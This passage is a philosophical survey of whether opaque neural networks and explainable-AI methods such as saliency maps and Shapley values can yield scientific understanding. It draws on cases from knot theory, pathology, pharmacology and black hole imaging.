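Sullivan denies that networks are that opaque. Engineers know how they trained a network and how well it does on new data, and they can use saliency maps to check what it responds to. She admits that these maps are only approximate, but thinks they are enough to "open the door to understanding the phenomenon". Her argument needs this step because without it, a network might be the kind of black box that she agrees is nearly useless.

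### Three networks that are equally opaque

Sullivan supports her thesis by comparing three networks which, she says, are equally opaque but differ in link uncertainty.

One is a 2017 network that classifies photographs of moles. Its makers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low. Sullivan thinks the network can help doctors and patients understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least if the patient has white skin, like most of the patients in the training set.

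Deep Patient, a neural network from 2016, predicts disease from medical records. Its developers trained it on about 700,000 patients and checked its predictions of 78 diseases on 76,214 of them. It improved accuracy by 15%, and did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. But it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. If they were right, the network was relying partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan concludes that Deep Patient suggests hypotheses for clinical trials and long-term studies, but does not yet explain why anyone falls ill.

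Link uncertainty is highest for a 2018 network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it told gay men from straight men 91% of the time, and lesbians from straight women 83% of the time. Its makers took this as support for the theory that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But they also noted that the network used grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with these hormones. Sullivan adds that much of the other evidence counts against the theory.

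These cases make it very plausible that the link matters. But they can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because she keeps it the same in all of them. Similarly, a gardener who plants the same seeds in three equally dry beds with different soils may learn that soil matters, but can't learn whether water does.

The way people discovered the weak links is also awkward for Sullivan. Her case against the orientation network depends on knowing that it used grooming and poses, and her doubts about Deep Patient depend on a guess about which records it used. Both are answers to the content question. Even the mole classifier needs such an answer, because dermatologists' excellent evidence that ragged borders indicate cancer does not support a network that relies on the ruler.

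### Using a network only for ideas

Eamon Duede, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, thinks that whether a network's opacity matters depends on how scientists use its output. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they defend them. Duede agrees that opacity is a serious problem when scientists present an output, such as a predicted protein structure, as a finding in its own right. But if the output only suggests where to look, they can justify what they find there by other means, and the network's opacity does no harm.

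His best case comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe knots with geometric quantities and also with algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. They suspected that the two were connected but didn't know how. In 2021 a group of researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, when chance would have given 25%, so there was probably something to find. The researchers then computed how sensitive the network's error was to each input, and three quantities stood out. These were the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, the meridional translation, and the longitudinal translation λ. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, as the real part of λ/μ, and conjectured how it related to the signature. They found knots that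 broke the conjecture, amended it, and proved that for every hyperbolic knot K

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

where σ is the signature, c is a constant, and vol and inj are two more geometric quantities. The proof does not mention the network. A mathematician who distrusts neural networks can check it line by line.

Duede's other case is a 2018 study of earthquake aftershocks. Existing theory scored 0.583 at predicting where aftershocks would occur, while a network scored 0.85. Guessing would score 0.5. Researchers compared the network's maps of likely aftershocks with maps of known physical quantities. They found that three of these quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Geophysicists had not thought those quantities relevant, but they could now build them into a theory and test it in the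 usual way.

Duede considers the objection that the knot researchers did not treat their network as a black box, since they measured its sensitivity to each input. He replies that the inputs were never opaque, and that the researchers could have found the three important ones by trying different combinations. This is true, but it shows only that they did not have to look inside the network. They still had to find out what its predictions depended on, and trying combinations of inputs is another way to do that. Duede also says that the earthquake study included no interpretive step, but the researchers looked for simple quantities that would reproduce the network's output, which is much like building a surrogate model.

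Duede is right that a proof or a tested theory can stand without the network that inspired it. But his examples count against the idea that scientists can ignore what the network has learned. If the knot researchers had stopped when their network reached 78% accuracy, they would have known that a connection existed but had very little idea what it was.

### Trusting an instrument

People often trust instruments they don't fully understand. Biologists relied on microscopes without knowing much optics, because they could check what they saw in other ways. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) applies this idea to the Event Horizon Telescope, a set of radio telescopes around the world that work together as one. Each pair of telescopes supplies only a few data points, and many different images would fit the data, so an algorithm has to fill in the gaps. The astronomers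 are collecting data faster than they can analyse it, and neural networks could speed up the analysis.

Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers could rely on an opaque method if they trained it on data covering a wide range of physical possibilities and kept track of the biases that their choices introduce. Astronomers should also test the method where they already have trustworthy results from other sources. Where they don't, they need independent methods that give the same answer.

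A search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope's archive illustrates how this can work. More than 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in the images, and engineers used these to train an automatic classifier. The classifier flagged 2,487 more, and scientists checked them and confirmed 1,701. This showed how often the classifier was wrong without anyone needing to know how it worked.

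By contrast, an algorithm called PRIMO produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that is about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO fills gaps in the data using what it learned from 30,720 simulated images. Doboszewski and Elder say that astronomers should not trust the extra detail, because nothing independent confirms it. PRIMO isn't a deep network and its workings are fairly transparent, so the problem is a lack of evidence, much as Sullivan would expect.

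Doboszewski and Elder describe their approach as similar to Sullivan's, but their conditions are for reliability. Astronomers can learn from a reliable picture that there is a ring of light, but they still need a theory to explain why. When Doboszewski and Elder turn from making images to explaining them, they become much more worried about opacity, and they call the simulations used for this a black box that does need opening. Astronomers have compared simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, with eleven observational constraints, and none satisfied all eleven. The simulations are so complicated that astronomers can't tell whether the physics is incomplete, one of the measurements is wrong, or the numerical methods are at fault.

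They also mention a network that used the properties of a single galaxy to estimate the density of matter in simulated universes to within 10%. It failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations, and it was hard to say why because nobody knew what the network had learned. An outside check like this can show that the link is broken but may not show where.

### What a network would have to contain

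The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied to Sullivan that her thesis is true only if "understanding" is meant in a weak sense. As Justin (2024) summarises their case in *Deep Learning in Science*, Sullivan's networks make good predictions, show that certain things are possible, and suggest what to study next. This may add to someone's objectual understanding, but it falls well short of explaining why anything happens. Räz and Beisbart even doubt that Deep Patient gives a how-possibly explanation of disease. Schelling's model shows how segregation could come about, whereas Deep Patient shows only that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records.

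Justin also has an example that seems to help Sullivan. A programmer wants to build Schelling's model but can't write the part that counts similar neighbours, so they download a function that does it and use it without reading its code. This does no harm, because the documentation describes what the function does. But a trained network has no such documentation, and it can't be tested on every possible input. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 10²³⁶. Engineers know what they trained the network to do and how often it succeeds on their test data, but that isn't the same as knowing which function it computes. Sullivan's comparison with factorials therefore doesn't carry over to trained networks.

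Beisbart developed the criticism in 2025, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*. He asks what it would take for scientists who have predicted something with a network to understand, on that basis, why it is so. He gives five conditions:

- They have an explanation, which is an argument that leads to the thing explained, includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and leaves out anything irrelevant.
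- The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
- They accept it.
- They can reason with it, for instance to work out what would happen if the circumstances were different.
- They are justified in accepting it.

He tests these on networks that predict the weather. In 2021 researchers trained a group of 32 networks with almost no meteorology built in, and their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Since then, networks have overtaken conventional models. If a network predicts a storm, we can write its prediction as an argument: the temperature and pressure have certain values now; later values depend on present ones in the way the network calculates; therefore there will be a storm. The second premise may be true, but it doesn't state a law or describe a mechanism, though it might break down into premises that do. Meteorologists know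 that a conventional simulation contains the equations of fluid motion because they put them there.

Beisbart's most favourable example is a network that learned the orbits of bodies in the solar system. Its makers searched for a formula that matched what it computed and found Newton's law of gravitation, so this network did contain an explanation. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the makers had built in Newton's second and third laws and a structure in which each connection stood for a force between two bodies.

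The remaining conditions are hard to meet if nobody knows what the explanation is. Scientists might have reason to believe that a network contains a correct explanation, but that doesn't tell them what the explanation is, just as believing that Berta knows where the party is doesn't tell anyone where to go. They might also learn to anticipate what the network will predict, or run it on altered inputs to see what changes. Beisbart thinks this may give them some objectual understanding, but he does not count it as explanatory understanding, because they are not reasoning from an explanation.

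He concludes that scientists who only train a network and use it to predict a phenomenon do not usually understand why the phenomenon happens. They could if they knew that the network contained an explanation, knew what the explanation was and could work with it. They can also learn about causes by running a model many times. In one study, a machine-learning model (not a neural network) reproduced the recorded rise in global temperature only when its inputs included human influences on the climate. This is evidence that humans helped cause the rise, provided that nothing else important changed along with those inputs. Researchers can be sure of that only if they already know a good deal about the climate.

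Beisbart also explains why low link uncertainty isn't enough for understanding. Scientists can have overwhelming evidence that a network tracks real correlations and still have no explanation of them. A barometer's readings, for example, are closely linked to the weather but don't explain it.

Beisbart's setting is deliberately narrow, and Sullivan could fairly say that nobody expects to understand storms by running a program once, and that she never claimed a network explains anything without help. But she did claim that Deep Patient would help to explain disease once scientists had reduced link uncertainty. If Beisbart is right, they would also need to find out what in the records the network was using and how that related to the causes of the disease.

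### How much of the thesis survives

Boge claims that a network's parameters, unlike Schelling's coins and rule, stand for nothing. This raises a different objection, because it affects what evidence can do. Schelling's model was based on the hypothesis that people move away when too few of their neighbours are like them, and researchers could check it. Researchers can also check Deep Patient's predictions, but the model provides no hypothesis about why people fall ill until somebody interprets it. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan accepts that machine-learning models, unlike traditional ones, are driven by data rather than by a theory or hypothesis.

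Sullivan answers Boge in *Do ML models represent their targets?* (2023), which compares networks to toy models, like Schelling's, from which we can learn about the world even though they hardly resemble it. A photograph of Barack Obama with its colours inverted looks less like him than an ordinary one, but anyone who knows how to reverse the colours can learn just as much from it. Likewise, the mole classifier shrinks photographs to 299 by 299 pixels and turns them into lists of numbers, which is harmless if we know how to translate back. She grants that a network's individual parameters may represent nothing, but she thinks it is enough if facts about the network as a whole, such as which features contributed most to a decision, translate into claims about moles.

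In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), Duede also regards networks as highly idealised models. But *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that when people use generic networks, they don't do the interpretive work that normally makes a model represent something. That seems right, and Sullivan's answer to Boge depends on somebody doing this work.

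Sullivan describes two steps scientists might take. First, they use an interpretability method, which is the XAI step, to turn the network's weights into a list of features that people can understand, for instance by calculating Shapley values. Then they connect those features to the phenomenon, perhaps by arguing that certain differences in pigment make a mole more likely to be cancerous. Sullivan also says that scientists may not know the right translation, that this may be where opacity becomes a problem, and that interpretability methods can fail because they introduce their own simplifications.

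So she does rely on XAI, as she did in 2022 when she used saliency maps to argue that networks are not complete black boxes. Räz and Beisbart, as Justin quotes them, warn that a saliency map can look fine when the model is not. If the maps are wrong about what a network uses, scientists may collect excellent evidence for a link between the phenomenon and something the network ignores.

Sullivan could say that not knowing what a network uses is a kind of link uncertainty, but then opacity would be one of the causes of link uncertainty, and she could no longer contrast the two. Her later paper *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) moves in this direction by separating external from internal opacity. As Doboszewski and Elder explain it, external opacity concerns whether what we extract from a model is true of the world, and internal opacity concerns whether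 it is true of the model.

Much of her thesis still holds despite this. Scientists can learn something about moles or knots without knowing how gradient descent arrived at a network's weights or following the arithmetic from input to output. She is also right that looking inside a network cannot show that a feature it relies on causes disease. That takes outside evidence, such as a clinical trial. But before they can design the trial, scientists need to know which feature to test, so they have to answer the content question at least in part. Sometimes they can do this just by changing the inputs and watching the outputs, as Duede says the knot researchers could have done.

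## The view that XAI can yield understanding if its explanations are tested

In 2022 Boge worried that nobody might be able to tell what a network had found. By 2025 he was more hopeful, at least about ordinary science. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that XAI can help scientists understand real phenomena, provided they draw hypotheses from its outputs and then test them. Axel Mosig is a bioinformatician at Ruhr University Bochum, and one of the paper's three case studies comes from his group.

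Proponents of this view think that a heatmap or a list of important features can lead to an explanation but is not one itself. Scientists must know enough to interpret it, and the resulting explanation must meet the same standards as any other in science.

### Explaining a model and explaining what it exploits

Boge and Mosig distinguish a narrow and a broad sense of "XAI" in reply to the objection that XAI explains models, whereas scientists want to explain the world. In the narrow sense, XAI explains how a model works, which covers the training and computation questions. The broad sense adds the content question, because it also includes methods that show which patterns in the data the model uses, and those patterns may point to whatever in the world produced them.

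Some methods serve only one of the two purposes. When Chang and colleagues erased the information about mass from collider data, they learned that their network relied on it, but not how. Boge and Mosig count this as XAI only in the broad sense. The information bottleneck framework, which describes how much information each layer keeps during training, counts only in the narrow sense, because it may explain how networks come to generalise but doesn't show what they have learned. LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps can serve either purpose. A scientist who runs LIME on cases she already understands will mostly learn about the model. If she runs it on cases that nobody understands, and the model is reliable, she may learn which features are associated with the phenomenon.

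Strevens and de Regt both hold that people must understand a theory or model before they can understand a phenomenon with it. This seems to be a problem for scientists who use opaque networks. Boge and Mosig answer that scientists need to understand only the simpler representation that the XAI method produces, not the network itself. They disagree with Räz and Beisbart, who think that scientists also need to know how the network combines its features.

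Räz and Beisbart have a point, because sometimes the whole finding is how the inputs combine. A ranking of features would give the two inputs of the exclusive-or network equal scores, since they matter equally, but it would do the same for a network that computed "and". Boge and Mosig could reply that one can discover the "exclusive or" by trying all four combinations of input values, without looking at the weights. This works for two inputs but gets much harder with thousands.

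On this view, scientists can reach understanding by first applying an XAI method to a successful network. This gives them an interpretable representation, meaning one from which they can easily draw inferences about the phenomenon, though a layperson may see only a strangely coloured picture. They combine the representation with what they already know to form an explanatory hypothesis. Then they work out what else should be true if the hypothesis is right, and test this with an experiment.

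AlphaFold2 shows why the middle steps matter. The network gives a confidence score for each part of a protein's predicted structure. Guo and colleagues treated this score as a measure of the part's flexibility and compared it with simulations of how proteins move. The score, a by-product of the network, turned out to carry information about motion, but only people with the simulations could see that. Boge and Mosig also use AlphaFold2 to argue against Sullivan, since a great deal of good evidence connects it to real proteins. They quote the science writer Philip Ball, who wrote that it "doesn't so much solve the protein-folding problem as evade it".

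### Lemons and just-so stories

Boge and Mosig use the history of scurvy to show why a method that works is not enough. James Lind, a British naval surgeon, showed that lemons cured the disease, and the navy later gave sailors a daily ration. But for more than a century the remedy kept failing and nobody knew why. Some suppliers had boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper, or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody knew why humans and guinea pigs got scurvy when most animals did not, either.

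The discovery of vitamin C explained nearly all of this. The body needs the vitamin to make collagen, and fresh lemons contain plenty of it, but the boiled juice and the limes did not contain enough. Once chemists knew the active ingredient, they could make it cheaply. A doctor with a reliable but unexplained network is in much the same position as a ship's captain with a barrel of lemon juice. The network may work very well, but when it stops working, the doctor won't know what to change.

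Explanations should be tested because plausible ones are easy to invent. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused some evolutionary biologists of telling "just so stories", in which every trait of an animal has a use. If one proposed use turned out to be wrong, the biologists could always think of another. They rarely considered that a trait might survive because it had never done enough harm for natural selection to remove it.

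Scientists can fall into the same habit with heatmaps. A pathologist can usually think of a reason why the tissue under a bright patch would matter, wherever the patch is. Boge and Mosig therefore require that some possible result would lead scientists to reject the hypothesis, and that the hypothesis be precise enough for them to say in advance what that result is. They conclude that each explanation has to be tested separately, not that biologists should give up explaining traits by natural selection, since some specific explanations of this kind have passed tests.

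### Scoring rival explanations

Boge and Mosig avoid Karl Popper's idea that one contrary result refutes a hypothesis, partly because the threshold for a contrary result is often arbitrary. They prefer to let rival hypotheses compete to explain new evidence. To score the competition they use a measure from Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, who set out several conditions that such a measure should satisfy and proved that only one function satisfies them all. The power of a hypothesis H to explain evidence E is

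[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. Everything here also assumes the background evidence that scientists already have. The score is 1 if H explains E perfectly, 0 if H is irrelevant to E, and −1 if H would perfectly explain the absence of E.

Suppose that a network has learned to recognise cancer, and its heatmap lights up certain regions of the tissue. According to hypothesis H, these regions are tumour. According to the rival H′, they are merely bright parts of the image. Give each a probability of 0.5 and assume that no other hypothesis is possible. A pathologist now stains the tissue to see whether the regions are tumour. Call a positive result E, and let P(E | H) = 0.9 and P(E | H′) = 0.1. (All these numbers are invented.) Then

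P(E) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

P(H | E) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9

P(H | not E) = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1

so H scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. The same calculation gives H′ a score of −0.8. A positive stain would count heavily for the tumour hypothesis and against its rival.

The heatmap is much weaker evidence. Suppose these regions have a 0.9 probability of lighting up under both hypotheses. Then H has a probability of 0.5 whether they light up or not, and the score is 0. So the heatmap suggested the tumour hypothesis but provides no reason to prefer it to the rival.

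A hypothesis can score high and still be improbable. If H had started with a probability of 0.01, a positive stain would give it an explanatory power of about 0.97 but raise its probability only to about 0.08. To guard against this, Boge and Mosig hold that evidence rules out a rival only if both hypotheses explained the earlier evidence and the rival would explain the absence of the new evidence almost perfectly. With these numbers, H′ scores only about 0.04 for explaining a negative stain, so the positive stain hasn't ruled it out.

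The formula also doesn't test whether H is an explanation at all, so "the barometer fell" would score well as an explanation of a storm. Eva and Stern, in *Causal Explanatory Power*, add that the measure does not properly capture how a cause's explanatory power varies with background knowledge, and they propose an amended version for causes. This matters for XAI because scientists who have found a predictive pattern often don't know whether it is more like vitamin C or the barometer.

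### Finding tumours in infrared images

Mosig's group had already turned the demand for tests into a definition. An ordinary classifier takes an input x and produces a label y. Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Falsifiable Explanations of Machine Learning Models*, consider models that also produce something people can interpret, so that

f(x) = (y, h)

where h might be a heatmap. They define a falsifiable explanation as a falsifiable hypothesis that connects h with the sample from which x came. By "sample" they mean the physical slice of tissue. If pathologists only look at the image again, they can check h against data they already have, but with the tissue they can do a new experiment.

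The group tried this on bowel tissue from 100 samples with tumours and 100 without. They used half for training and divided the rest equally between validation and testing. An infrared microscope measured each point of tissue at 427 wavelengths, which produced too much data to inspect by eye. The labels recorded whether a patch of tissue was cancerous but not where in the patch the tumour lay. The network gave each pixel an activation between 0 and 1, and a final unit pooled the activations to classify the patch. Training raised activation in cancerous patches and lowered it in healthy ones. The designers also penalised the network for marking more than 95% of a cancerous patch, since otherwise it could have classified the patch correctly by marking all of it.

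Their hypothesis was that active pixels correspond to tumour and the tissue associated with it. To test it, they stained three sections from the test set with the standard dyes that pathologists use. A pathologist outlined the tumour-associated regions, and the group compared the outlines with the network's map using the Dice score:

2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here A and B are the two regions and the bars denote their size. The score is 0 if they don't overlap and 1 if they coincide. All the scores were above 0.5, which Schuhmacher and colleagues describe as good agreement.

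That seems generous. The active regions consistently lay inside the pathologist's outlines, and a region that lies entirely inside another scores 0.5 when it covers a third of it. So the network could have missed more than half of the tumour-associated tissue and still passed. The test also covered only three sections, and it is not obvious what score would have led the group to reject the hypothesis. The test does make it unlikely that the network was responding to something unrelated to tumours, but it is much weaker than the idea behind it.

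Boge and Mosig think the case also did not improve pathologists' understanding of cancer. The hypothesis explains why the network classified a piece of tissue as cancerous, but pathologists already knew what tumours were, so they only came to understand the model a little better.

### Slides that reveal a genetic defect

Their second case involves a mechanism inside the body. Cells normally repair mistakes in newly copied DNA. In some tumours the repair genes are defective, so mistakes pile up, especially in short repeated sequences called microsatellites. This microsatellite instability leads to abnormal proteins that the immune system can recognise, so immune cells crowd into the tumour. Knowing which tumours are unstable helps doctors predict whether immunotherapy will work, but they usually need a laboratory test to detect the instability.

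In *Fully transformer-based biomarker prediction from colorectal cancer histology*, Wagner, Reisenbüchler and colleagues (2023) predicted instability from ordinary stained slides, using tissue from 9,048 patients in ten groups. On tissue removed in surgery, their method detected 97% of the unstable tumours, and 99% of the tumours it classified as stable were stable. The method divides each slide into as many as 12,000 small tiles and uses one network to summarise each tile as 768 numbers. A second network then relates every tile to every other and makes a prediction for the patient. Its parallel parts, called attention heads, weight the tiles differently, and researchers can draw a heatmap from each head.

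Boge and Mosig report that one of the eight heatmaps showed the network using regions rich in mucus, which are causally linked to instability. The other maps also fitted what pathologists would expect from the known mechanism. These results are encouraging for using the network in hospitals. But Boge and Mosig say that the interpretation depended almost entirely on background knowledge. Pathologists needed to know the mechanism already to make sense of the maps, so they could not then use the maps to test it.

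Philosophers of science call evidence "use-novel" if nobody used it to construct the hypothesis it supports. The maps contained no such evidence. If a map had highlighted tissue with no role in the known mechanism, pathologists could have formed a new hypothesis and tested it in the laboratory.

Another method, HIPPO, gets closer to this. According to *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, it was better than attention maps at identifying the regions that led a network to miss a mutation. In a proof-of-concept study, the researchers also used it to generate hypotheses about which melanoma patients might benefit from immunotherapy. On Boge and Mosig's view, these hypotheses would count as explanations only after further experiments.

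### Caffeine and drugs with two targets

Boge and Mosig think their third case meets all their requirements. It comes from pharmacology, where chemists want to know why some compounds act on two proteins while similar ones act on only one. In *Machine learning reveals that structural features distinguishing promiscuous and non-promiscuous compounds*, Feldmann and Bajorath had found that the answer depends on the proteins. A model that could pick out the two-target compounds for one pair of proteins typically did no better than guessing on another pair.

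Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath (2021), in *Explainable machine learning predictions of dual-target compounds reveal characteristic structural features*, therefore looked for structures that mattered for particular pairs of targets. One pair was monoamine oxidase B, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and the A2A adenosine receptor. Both are targets for Parkinson's drugs. From a public database, they took 52 compounds known to act on both and 5,498 known to act on only one.

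The researchers described each compound by the groups of atoms it contains, each made up of an atom and its neighbours up to two bonds away. They then trained random forests, which are collections of decision trees. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of two-target compounds classified correctly and the share of one-target compounds classified correctly, was 0.95. In one test run the model found 23 of the 26 two-target compounds but also flagged 85 one-target compounds, so most of its positive predictions were wrong according to the labels.

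Next they calculated Shapley values. For each two-target compound that the model had classified correctly, they took the five features that contributed most, out of about 47 in a typical compound. This gave 35 different features, and they kept the ten that came up most often. When they marked these on drawings of the molecules, the features joined up, and in many compounds they formed the structure of caffeine.

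| | Acts on both targets | Acts on one target |
|---|---|---|
| Contains caffeine | 27 | 135 |
| Does not contain caffeine | 25 | 5,363 |

About 17% of the compounds with a caffeine core were recorded as acting on both targets, compared with about 0.5% of the rest. For a second pair of proteins, the same procedure identified a different structure, coumarin, which was present in 45% of the two-target compounds.

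Boge and Mosig infer the chemical hypothesis that a caffeine core causes compounds of a certain class to act on both targets. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found a 2008 study by Pretorius and colleagues that had reported caffeine derivatives with this double action. Boge and Mosig count this finding as the additional test.

### Was it a discovery?

Chemists had known about these compounds for years. *In silico studies of natural product-like caffeine derivatives* describes how Pretorius and colleagues deliberately made a series of caffeine derivatives and measured their effect on both proteins. A 2010 review, *Why Do We Need Multifunctional Neuroprotective and Neurorestorative Drugs*, includes a diagram of two-target drugs that chemists had developed from caffeine for Parkinson's disease. The 2021 study was therefore a rediscovery, and is most fairly treated as a test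 with a known answer, which the method passed. Feldmann and colleagues reasonably call it a proof of concept.

Old evidence can still be a good test, since use-novelty depends on whether anyone used the evidence, not on its date. Boge and Mosig write that the 2008 compounds were clearly distinct from those in the 2021 sample. But the sample came from ChEMBL, a database of published measurements, and Feldmann and colleagues do not say whether it included the 2008 compounds. If it did, some of the confirming evidence had already been used to build the model.

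The labels are also a problem, because a compound can be labelled as two-target only if somebody has tested it on both targets. Chemists who suspected that caffeine derivatives would act on both had a reason to run both tests, so some of the difference between 17% and 0.5% may reflect their choices. Feldmann and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 135 caffeine compounds in the one-target group may never have been tested on the second protein. They found records of weak activity against that protein for 17 of these compounds. The problem is less serious than a tumour classifier detecting rulers, since the caffeine derivatives that Pretorius and colleagues made do act on both proteins, but the sample can't show how much the caffeine core contributes.

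A laboratory could find out by testing the remaining caffeine compounds on both proteins, or by altering the core and seeing whether the double action disappears. Boge and Mosig suggest the second kind of experiment, or comparing varied compounds with and without caffeine. Lamens and Bajorath (2023), in *Explaining Multiclass Compound Activity Predictions Using Counterfactuals and Shapley Values*, did something similar on a computer, looking for small changes to a compound that would change its predicted class. This shows what the model would predict for the altered molecule, but someone would still have to make the molecule and test it.

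In *Explaining Accurate Predictions of Multitarget Compounds with Machine Learning Models*, Lamens and Bajorath (2023) reported the unexpected finding that models built for single targets could also predict multi-target compounds accurately. This may mean that acting on two targets needs no explanation beyond whatever explains acting on each.

The model was also not a neural network. Programs can calculate exact Shapley values for decision trees, whereas for large networks they generally have to approximate. The strongest of the three cases is therefore some evidence that Boge and Mosig's route can work, but little evidence that it works for deep learning.

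### Exploration, and three paths to understanding

If XAI mostly supplies ideas, it might be better to judge it by how good those ideas are. In *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Zednik and Boelsen (2020) recommend XAI as a tool for exploration and describe three uses.

One use of XAI is to find out what a model is a model of. Zednik and Boelsen think Sullivan's link uncertainty is really a kind of opacity, that of not knowing why a model makes its predictions. Shapley values might show whether Deep Patient predicts diabetes from a patient's weight or merely from age. They might also reveal a regularity nobody had noticed.

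XAI can also suggest causes. Some tools search for small changes to an input that would change the output. If a bank's model would give a customer a better credit score for a higher income, then a higher income will improve the score, because the model sets it. In medicine the model may be wrong about the patient, so Zednik and Boelsen call such inferences "insecure", though they can still be useful. In an example Zednik and Boelsen invented, a tool finds that Deep Patient would lower its estimate of diabetes risk for patients who lost weight and also had no sleep apnoea. Doctors could then study whether excess weight is more dangerous in people with apnoea.

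The last use is to suggest how brains work. In 2016, Cichy and colleagues used 118 photographs and measured how differently a network responded to each pair. They did the same with recordings of people's brains and compared the two sets of differences. The layers of the network matched successive stages of human vision, which suggested that the demands of recognising objects may have shaped both.

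Zednik and Boelsen are satisfied if XAI provides starting points. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*, asks where scientists can go from there. He distinguishes the proximate aim of using XAI, explaining something about a model, from the ultimate aim, which depends on the setting. The ultimate aim might be to save lives in a hospital, while in science it is to understand phenomena, and he describes three paths to that understanding.

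On the first path, scientists use XAI to work out how a network makes its predictions, and so learn a new way of studying the phenomenon. For instance, they might find that the network relies on a feature they had never thought relevant. On the second, they use XAI to find out which variables matter and then build a separate, explanatory model that makes the same predictions. Faucett and colleagues did part of this in particle physics in 2021, by comparing a network's decisions with decisions based on variables that physicists understand. Others search for a formula that reproduces what a network has learned. On the third, scientists skip XAI and learn what they can from the predictions alone. Boge thinks this gives some objectual understanding but usually much less than an explanation would.

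The second path looks most promising, because it ends with a model that scientists can state, criticise and test without the network. But Boge admits that the examples so far come from well-understood benchmark data, and that producing such a model may be much harder with new data that nobody understands.

Some engineers are more confident. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue that XAI combined with causal reasoning can extract causal mechanisms from networks. They cite a study in which researchers used a method related to Shapley values to identify the most important structures in a turbulent flow, then trained a controller to act on those structures. The controller was very effective. This was a demanding practical test of the XAI output, but passing a practical test doesn't establish understanding, since Lind's lemons also passed one when he didn't know why they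 cured scurvy.

Vinuesa and colleagues also warn that explanations can be illusory, and they want researchers to check them for stability and faithfulness. These checks would show whether an explanation fits the network, whereas Boge and Mosig's experiments are meant to show whether a hypothesis fits the world. A hypothesis could pass either kind of test and fail the other.

### How much credit is left for XAI

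None of Boge and Mosig's three cases gave scientists a new explanation of a phenomenon. Without XAI, pathologists would have known just as much about cancer in the infrared study, and the same mechanism in the study of microsatellite instability. Chemists would still have known that caffeine derivatives can act on both proteins, though the method did pick out caffeine without anyone specifying what to look for.

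The knot study that Duede discusses is a better example of their route than any of their own examples, because it led to a new theorem. The XAI step was simple, but without it the mathematicians would have had to guess which quantities to look at. However, mathematical proof is conclusive in a way that experiments on tissue can't be, and the theorem does not describe a mechanism.

Boge and Mosig could fairly reply that XAI is being held to an unusual standard. People need background knowledge to learn from any scientific model, and Boge and Mosig regard the difference between XAI and other models as one of degree. Similarly, a telescope can contribute to a discovery even though the astronomer had to know some astronomy to make it.

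How much XAI helps, though, depends on how much scientists already know. When they know a great deal, as they do about unstable tumours, an XAI output is easy to interpret but adds little. When they know very little, it could add a lot, but they may not be able to interpret it, which was Boge's original worry about exploratory research. XAI should help most in between, when scientists have a meaningful name for every input but don't know which inputs matter. The mathematicians studying knots were in that position, and a chemist who had never read about caffeine derivatives would have been too.

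Testing also makes the accuracy of the XAI method less important. Suppose that a heatmap misrepresents what a network relies on, but gives a pathologist an idea that later experiments confirm. The experiments support the idea just as well as if the heatmap had been right. A failed experiment is harder to interpret. The heatmap may have been wrong about the network, the network may have relied on a spurious pattern in the data, or the pathologist may have misread a good clue. Scientists who cannot tell which of these happened will not know whether to distrust the XAI method, the network or their own theory.

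## The view that XAI explains models and not the world

Boge and Mosig want scientists to test the hypotheses they draw from XAI. Sceptics object that XAI's outputs are only about the model.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known sceptic is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that an "explanation" in XAI is usually a second model that imitates the first. Rudin thinks the word "explanation" is misleading because it refers here to how a model works, not how the world works.

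She also argues that such explanations "must be wrong". If the imitation matched the black box perfectly, people could use the imitation instead. So an explanation of a black box that people still need is inaccurate somewhere, and its users may not know where. This is a good argument against treating a surrogate model as a copy, but it doesn't apply to all of XAI. For example, the explanation "the network relies on the ruler" can be exactly true without reproducing anything the network computes.

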